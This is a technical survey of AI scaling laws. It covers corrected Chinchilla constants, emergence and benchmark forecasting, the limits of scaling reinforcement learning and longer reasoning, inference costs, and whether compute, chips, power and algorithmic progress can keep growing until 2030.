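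Hoffmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know how to divide a compute budget, roughly 6 × N × D, between model size (N, the number of parameters) and training data (D, the number of tokens). For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The earlier experiments had used the same learning-rate schedule (which sets how fast training adjusts the model) for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of the earlier models were also very small.

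To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much training compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. Developers could therefore get a one-time improvement from the same amount of compute by training smaller models on more data.

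The advice held up better than the published constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the formula didn't fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting software had stopped too early.

| | E | A | B | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
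| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 | about 20 |

The corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla.

The corrected constants imply that the loss above the floor is proportional to C^−0.178 if a developer divides the compute optimally. Ten times more compute removes 34% of that loss, and halving the loss takes about 50 times more compute. The next table applies the formula at several budgets.

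| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.49 | 2.31 | |
| 10²² | 0.32 | 2.14 | 7.1% |
| 10²³ | 0.21 | 2.03 | 5.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.14 | 1.96 | 3.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.09 | 1.91 | 2.4% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.06 | 1.88 | 1.7% |

The total loss is clearly levelling off, while the loss above the floor keeps falling by the same factor. Both columns come from one formula, so here too the shape depends on the measure chosen.

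The bottom rows extrapolate far beyond the models in the fit. The standard error of the floor is 0.03, about as large as the gain from the last tenfold increase. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's forecasts get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models grows. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any such law as a local description of the data, since its slope can differ between ranges.

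### How a small fall in loss becomes a large gain

According to the corrected formula, Gopher should have a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, a difference of 1.3%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. (The two models also differed in some details of training, such as the optimiser, which may have contributed.)

One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a solution is right, and a better model raises the probability of getting that token right from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(9), or 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.002, about a thousandth of a total loss of 2. The model now solves most of the problems it used to fail. A fall in loss can also bring little benefit, if it comes mostly from tokens that nobody cares about. Equal falls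 in loss therefore needn't be equally useful, and a loss close to its minimum doesn't mean that ability is close to its limit.

The gain also depends on where the score starts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe benchmark scores with the formula

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, and A and α differ between benchmarks. If α is about 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(Q).

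| Compute | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 31.6% | 21.6 |
| 1,000 | 56.2% | 24.6 |
| 10,000 | 75.0% | 18.8 |
| 100,000 | 86.6% | 11.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 93.1% | 6.5 |

On this benchmark, ten times more compute can buy 25 points or 6, with no change in the scaling law.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would fail to predict such an ability. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

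Their most striking case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, so more scale was enough.

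Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. If an answer has five digits and earns credit only when all five are right, increasing the accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 3% to 33% to 77%. A metric with partial credit would show steady improvement. Wei and colleagues had found that on six emergent tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance.

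They also pointed out that partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because many emergent tasks are multiple-choice. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that scores on such tasks can also be erratic because they depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that raises the right option from 20% to 30% still fails if a wrong option has 35%, but succeeds if the strongest wrong option has 25%.

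Some sudden jumps in capability are probably real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, and changing the metric doesn't remove that threshold. This shows that true thresholds exist, but one artificial task can't show that they are common in frontier models.

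A jump can matter to users even if the underlying improvement is smooth. A program with one wrong line in twenty may not run, so a metric that gives no partial credit can be the closest to what people need.

### How well can researchers predict scores?

Developers want to predict how well a model will do before they pay to train it. They often use small models to estimate how loss falls with compute, then fit an S-curve that converts loss into a benchmark score, as Meta did for Llama 3. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the usual version of this method assumes that average loss is enough to predict every score and that the relationship between loss and score is logistic. The first assumption can fail. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical loss differed substantially in how well they did on tasks.

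Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores improve predictably as loss falls. Of 46 tasks from an earlier experiment, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores either got worse as models improved, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Details of the set-up also mattered, as CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was predictable in one research group's experiments but irregular in another's.

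The 39% figure is pessimistic because Lourie and colleagues required a nearly straight line after a simple transformation. They counted sudden S-shaped gains as irregular, though another method might predict some of them. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of different sizes, trained in different ways, all fell on a single curve relating loss to performance. However, it averaged accuracy over five tasks, and an average can be predictable even when results on the individual tasks aren't. For harder tasks, it measured the loss on the correct answer instead of the score.

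Two-step forecasts can be very accurate when they use the loss on each task's correct answers instead of the general loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted a score of 38.4% on CORE, a collection of tasks, and the model scored 38.7%.

Krajewski and colleagues argue for predicting benchmark scores without predicting the loss first, because errors in the two steps compound. Across 12 benchmarks, their formula was off by an average of 2.0 points when predicting models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. They compared it with a broken scaling law, a formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) that joins several power laws with smooth bends. That formula was off by 2.5 points on average, but each was more accurate on six benchmarks. With enough bends, a broken scaling law can match any smooth curve, so a good fit to past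 results is weak evidence that it will forecast well.

A step of 6.7 times is small compared with the step between some model generations. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's score on GSM8K using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The large model scored 25.9%, which was 13 points higher than a standard scaling law predicted. Adding models with up to a tenth of its compute hardly improved the prediction, because they still scored close to zero.

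Van Adrichem and colleagues got around this by giving the models hints, such as a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half of the words visible, even a model with a ten-thousandth of the large model's compute scored above 7%. They fitted one formula to both compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero to predict scores without hints. Their best version, in which a stronger model influenced the choice of each word, came within three points of the actual score. So an ability that seems to appear suddenly can show measurable signs in much smaller models. However, the largest model tested had only 25 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that hints work as well for frontier models on long tasks.

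According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI had some success forecasting GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The overall trend was smooth, but larger models did worse than smaller ones on some problems.

### The Scaling Paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable returns. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, like the one in OpenAI's o1 chart, means that linear gains require exponentially more compute, which computer scientists usually take as a sign of a brute-force method. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every step, but each step still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

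He makes a similar point about the law from Kaplan and colleagues. If we define accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This is slower than exponential growth but still extremely steep. It is hard to see in the published charts because the compute axis covers many more orders of magnitude than the loss axis.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but the 20th power depends on how he defines accuracy. If accuracy is instead 1 divided by the loss above the floor, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that compute grows with about the 5.6th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about 50 times more compute instead of a million. Neither definition measures how useful the model is. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make the picture worse, because the loss falls more slowly than a power law. That is true of the total loss, since no amount of compute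 can halve a loss of 3 if the floor is 1.82.

Ord accepts much of the reply to his argument. Progress over time has been impressive because developers have quadrupled training compute every year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and the loss above the floor falls by 22% a year. He also grants that the benefits may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. A slightly more reliable model might do a job the previous one couldn't, and customers might pay far more for it. Spending exponentially more could then be a good investment, though Ord's point about cost would still hold.

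### Did the laws fail in late 2024?

Bloomberg's report on Orion was one of several in late 2024 about disappointing results from scaling. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collected the claims. Employees said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but that the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model was reportedly improving more slowly than expected, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

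These accounts came from anonymous staff and included no measured loss, but the two claims about Orion fit the Chinchilla formula. For a model of fixed size, the last three quarters of a training run quadruple the data it has seen. This removes about 40% of the loss due to limited data, or roughly a fifth of all the loss above the floor. By Ord's figures, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took nearly 70 times more compute, which would remove about half of the loss above the floor. So if Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, the rest of the run should have brought a much smaller gain than that step did. The reports don't show whether Orion should have matched GPT-4 sooner.

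The employees also described a shortage of high-quality text. Synthetic data generated by other models reportedly made Orion too similar to earlier models. The formula assumes that developers can keep adding fresh text of similar quality. A data shortage would prevent them from doing so, but it wouldn't contradict the formula.

Altman wrote that there was no wall, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off, though he added that it could happen at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start his own company, thought the age of scaling had given way to a new age of discovery. All three had a commercial interest in their answers.

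OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scores 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 11 points above GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute. If it was ten times GPT-4's, and algorithms also improved threefold a year for two years, effective compute grew about 90-fold and each tenfold increase added about six points. The uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone widens that estimate to between four and nine points. The gain is real, but users already had a better model for difficult problems in OpenAI's o1, which had scored five points higher two months earlier.

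GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it. More pre-training can't explain that gain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can substantially change scores even when pre-training compute stays the same, and reinforcement learning had become the most important of these stages. GPT-5 therefore didn't test the pre-training laws. A small improvement from a model with 100 times GPT-4's pre-training compute would have been much stronger evidence against them.

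Developers have disclosed little about the scale of pre-training in their 2026 models. The fivefold price increase for Claude Mythos Preview suggests a much larger model. If it had five times as many parameters and five times as much data, it took 25 times as much compute, and the loss above the floor would have fallen by about 44%. This is a rough guess, because prices also reflect profit margins and demand. Total training compute has also become harder to interpret, because later stages can now use as much as pre-training, and the formulas from 2020 and 2022 cover only pre-training.

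### What would a trillion dollars buy?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used scaling trends to forecast how often AI-written programs would work at different training budgets.

| Computing budget | Programs that work | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | about 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% | 10% |

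From $100 million upwards, each tenfold increase in the budget removes about a fifth of the failures. The gain shrinks from ten points for the first step to about three points for each of the last three steps.

At least on HumanEval, models long ago passed the score forecast for a trillion dollars of training, though none cost anywhere near that much. GPT-4 scored 67%, close to the forecast for $10 million, but GPT-5 scored 93% and o4-mini 99%. The latest models in late 2024 cost up to about $100 million to train, according to DeepLearning.AI, and the forecast for that amount was 75%. Some of the difference may come from HumanEval problems appearing in the training data, since the test has been public for years.

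CSET estimated what more money would do if developers kept using the same methods, so the later scores don't refute its estimates. CSET also noted that record pass rates already exceeded its figures because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. It concluded that ingenuity could achieve more than large investments, and that conclusion has held up much better than the table.

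## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

DeepSeek's R1 outscores V3 on the ECI without extra pre-training. DeepSeek got that gain by training the model further on problems with checkable answers and letting it reason for longer before replying. Developers pay for the training once, but the longer reasoning adds to their costs every time someone uses the model.

### Learning from its own attempts

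Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works by comparing a model's own attempts. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times, and a program that checks the final answers marks one of them correct. The correct attempt gets a reward of +1 and the others get −1, so the average is −0.5. The correct attempt is 1.5 above that and each wrong one is 0.5 below it, so training makes the steps in the correct attempt more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely.

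A pre-trained model may be able to produce every step of a solution but combine the steps correctly in only one of four attempts. Reinforcement learning can make the successful approach the model's usual one without giving it any new text. The method compares each attempt's result with the average of the four, so the model learns nothing if all four succeed or all four fail. It therefore depends on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

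Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* examines an early reasoning model that did somewhat better than its base model when both used the same number of tokens. Most of its improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which the training had made worthwhile.

The first reasoning models needed little extra training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for its earlier model, o1.

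### An S-curve in training compute

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the results of reinforcement learning as scaling laws predict those of pre-training. They described a model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that are correct, with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. In their longest run B was 1.7, which gives these values:

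| Compute (M = 1) | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |

Starting from the midpoint, a tenfold increase in compute brings nearly half of the total gain, and another tenfold increase adds only the last 2%. A lower midpoint (M) or a steeper curve (higher B) gets the model close to the ceiling sooner, but only a higher A raises the ceiling.

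The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which Khatri and colleagues kept out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each of those 1,000 problems 16 times.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half followed the curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100%. When Khatri and colleagues left out more of the early results, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's didn't change. This is good evidence for the S-curve, though the forecast covered only a doubling of compute.

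### Which choices raised the ceiling?

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% | |
| Newer formulas for turning results into updates (CISPO, GSPO) | Much higher | |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model with a sixth of the compute |
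| Generating attempts continuously, without waiting for each update | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling the results | About the same | Somewhat different |

A choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may only speed up a strong one. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most versions reached about the same ceiling, including those with the older update formula or the less precise arithmetic. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed by up to about two points, so small differences mean little.

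The 64.5% ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. The maximum possible score was 100%, so the test itself didn't impose this limit. A developer who reached it could use a larger model, allow longer answers or collect different problems, and each change would start a new S-curve. A fix to the arithmetic alone raised one ceiling by nine points. Developers may not always find another improvement, but a flattening curve in one experiment is weak evidence that the whole field is flattening.

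A ceiling is also hard to detect before training reaches it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the training results almost perfectly, because the plateau usually takes more compute to reach than most researchers have. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Developers planning to use ten times more compute can't rely on either curve.

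### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord bases his estimate on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes, but Ord worked out that each covers a roughly 100-fold increase.

Using 100 times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The first gain is about twice the second, whether measured in percentage points or in log-odds (2.8 versus 1.4). Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times more compute.

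A later OpenAI chart supports the estimate. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on a version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. Ord also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two other tests. His rule predicts this if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but this evidence is weaker because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much GPT-5 had.

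Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first, because developers had started with so little of it. The next table shows the total after each tenfold increase, with pre-training compute fixed at 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
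| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

By Ord's rule, each row gives roughly the same benefit as tripling the number of tokens in every answer. The first row barely increases training compute, but the last increases it nearly tenfold. A chart from xAI suggested that in July 2025 its Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, which is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Writing in October 2025, he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning after GPT-5. After that, developers would have to rely mostly on longer reasoning for improvements.

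### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain, but questions the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points read from charts without numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's score rose more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as an older method's. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed from four to two, so 10,000-fold would become 100-fold.

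Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and a steeper curve can flatten sooner. But OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget, so there was probably room for improvement. Ord's figure describes OpenAI's early reasoning models reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what later methods can achieve.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, raises a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If a model moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and uses ten times as many tokens, its cost relative to a person's wages for the same work stays the same. That can continue for as long as models can handle longer tasks. But a model that spends ten times more on the same one-hour task gets closer to the point where hiring a person would be cheaper. Redwood Research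 suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came with longer tasks rather than more spending on the same tasks, but it illustrates the argument with made-up data. A test would compare the growth in cost with the growth in task length.

### What longer reasoning costs

Suppose a score rises from 20% to 80% when a model uses 100 times more tokens, as in Ord's reading of the o1 chart. If the score rises with the logarithm of tokens, each tenfold increase adds 30 points. The table assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, and the last column assumes this price falls tenfold in a year.

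| Tokens per problem | Score | Cost per problem | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| 10,000 | 50% | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 100,000 | 80% | $1.00 | $0.10 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens costs nine cents more per problem and solves 30 more problems in every hundred, so each extra solution costs 30 cents. In the next step, each extra solution costs $3. A customer who values a solution at $1 should stop a little beyond 10,000 tokens, even though the score would keep rising.

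A year later, ten cents per problem buys a score of 80% instead of 50%. Higher scores still cost more, so the best result can become more expensive even as every earlier result becomes cheaper.

A single benchmark score doesn't show how much was spent to reach it. METR (2026) describes two ways to summarise a model whose score depends on spending. Evaluators can report the score at which more spending stops helping, unless the score never levels off. They can instead report the cost of reaching a fixed score, but only if the model can reach it.

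### Old results get cheaper while records get dearer

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, so longer reasoning counted towards the cost. The cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and nearly twelvefold a year on a mock AIME. They had too few models to establish whether it fell on SWE-bench Verified.

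Over the same period, the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The questions on these benchmarks stayed the same, so larger tasks can't explain the increase. Some of it came from larger models and some from longer reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost. The next table covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

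| Benchmark | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at constant cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on the other two tests. The estimate of one half is uncertain, because adjusting for cost made no difference to the rate of progress among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond.

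Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Developers can also make answers cheaper by spending more on training, such as by training a small model on a large one's output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute about tenfold. Prices can therefore fall partly because costs have shifted from use to training.

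Estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary widely. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall per year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token at a given level of capability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last seven months of that period. Most of the gap probably arises because Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given result, including models that need fewer tokens, while Zhu tracked list prices per token across the market.

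Zhu's result also depends on the capability scale. When he removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in price shrank to about 30% a year. His data can't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord reports that o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and that by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI therefore thinks the burden of longer reasoning is temporary for any given ability. It warns that small models trained on a larger model's output tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, which would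 make the fall in cost look larger than it is.

### A step or a new slope?

If reasoning models had brought only a one-off gain, the best ECI score would have jumped to about 137 in September 2024, then risen 6 points a year as before, reaching about 149 by September 2026. GPT-5 passed that level a year earlier, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167. Epoch AI still put the rate at 14 points a year in November 2026, so the faster growth has continued for two years after the first reasoning models appeared.

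The faster rate could still be temporary. Ord estimates that developers increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold by October 2025 without more than doubling the total cost of training. They can't repeat an increase of that size for so little extra money. If this inexpensive growth was the main cause of the faster rate, progress should slow once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training. Genewein and colleagues think developers have begun to reach that point.

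The index showed no slowdown by late November 2026, when the best score was 173. This is evidence against the idea that the gains would end once reinforcement learning was no longer cheap. It is consistent with Ord's expectation that longer reasoning would keep raising scores at a growing cost. Better training methods and larger pre-trained models could also have kept the rate up, and developers have disclosed too little to separate these causes.

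The ECI doesn't hold the cost of answers constant, so some of its rise may come from spending more on each one. If higher spending accounted for the same share of the ECI's rise as it did of the gains on GPQA Diamond, the index would rise about 7 points a year at constant cost, barely faster than before reasoning models. Using the share from the mock AIME instead, it would rise about 12 points a year. Among the latest releases, GPT-6 Astra cost more per task than its predecessor, while GPT-6.2 Astra cost less, according to OpenAI's figures.

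## Can the inputs keep growing, and could AI research by AI replace them?

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply only because they had started with so little of it, and further growth is expensive. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, a leading model in 2030 will need about 250 to 600 times as much as one in 2026. Someone will have to build, power and pay for the chips, unless AI systems become good enough at AI research to make progress with less compute.

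### How fast each input is growing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected recent estimates of the main inputs:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models | 4- to 5-fold |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Staff at frontier developers | 2- to 3-fold |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3-fold |
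| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5- to 10-fold |

The figure in the first row is based mostly on older models, because developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024. It is also higher than the figure in the second row. A single training run can't use a growing share of the world's AI chips forever, so either growth in training compute must eventually slow or chip production must speed up.

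The range for efficiency is wide partly because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually work out how much of a model's improvement its training compute explains, and credit the rest to better algorithms. If a model used half as much compute as they think, its algorithms were twice as efficient as they calculate. The estimates also cover different things:

| What the estimate covers | Growth per year |
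|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5-fold |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5-fold |
| Pre-training of language models, estimated in 2024 | 3-fold |
| All stages of training, estimated in 2025 | 3.5-fold |
| Benchmark results of recent models | 6-fold |
| All stages of training, estimated in 2026 | 10-fold |

Estimates that include reinforcement learning and other later training stages tend to be higher, since much of the recent improvement came from those stages. Better training data can also look like better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

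### Better algorithms may need more compute

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Most of the rest went to experiments. If compute for experiments stopped growing while good ideas became harder to find, efficiency would improve more slowly.

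Some methods also pay off only in large models, which may be why efficiency has grown faster at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If algorithmic efficiency (A) is 1,000 and training compute (T) is 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better doesn't raise capability, because the model is too small to benefit, but ten times more compute raises it 100-fold, to a million. If capability works this way, researchers who credited the whole rise to compute or to algorithms alone would badly misjudge what happens when compute stops growing.

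A more hopeful explanation may be that developers found methods that suit large models because they expected to build such models. If they couldn't get more compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need it.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

Suppose again that capability is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows threefold a year instead of tenfold, capability rises by 0.48 points a year instead of 1. A similar cut on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would lower the current gain of 14 points a year to just under 7, about the rate for models without reasoning.

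The slowdown could be worse if progress in algorithms depends on experiments. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, if investment in hardware stopped growing but algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, capability would still gain 0.65 points a year. If efficiency growth instead slowed in proportion to the growth of compute, efficiency would rise only 1.4-fold a year and effective compute 2.1-fold, and capability would gain 0.32 points a year.

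In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built this dependence into a forecast of METR's time horizon. They assume that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. Since both compute and the time horizon had grown at steady exponential rates, their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute's growth rate halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

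They then used OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date implied by the trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In each family, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, as the theory requires. The rise levelled off somewhat at the top, but part of that disappeared when they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They don't consider two families decisive, and they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

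The time horizon's recent growth is a harder test of the model. METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. If the time horizon's growth rate were proportional to that of compute, compute growth would have had to speed up from fourfold a year to about 20-fold. Reinforcement learning compute did grow that fast, but from a tiny base, and total compute almost certainly didn't. Even allowing for METR's change of tasks, the model probably understates how much progress can speed up without more compute. It may still be right that less compute would slow progress.

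### Power, chips, money and data

Epoch AI is more optimistic about the inputs themselves. For *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, it extrapolated the compute, power and data needed to keep current trends going until 2030. Epoch AI (2026) says it found that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome. This doesn't contradict the slowdown forecast, because developers might be able to keep scaling until 2030 but decide in 2028 that it isn't worth the price.

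Epoch AI's analysis suggests that power supply needn't stop the trend before 2030, but local opposition is already stopping some projects. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancellations over the past three years add up to $85 billion. Some of that capacity may move elsewhere, so the cancellations probably reduce total growth by less than the full capacity of the cancelled projects.

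**Chips.** Total AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, but Genewein and colleagues describe a limit on how much of it can be used. Chips have to exchange data with memory and with one another, and as models grow, chips can spend more of their time waiting for data. Developers could then buy twice as many chips and get less than twice as much useful compute. Epoch AI expects chip supply and the other inputs to remain manageable until 2030, and nobody has a firm date for a limit after that.

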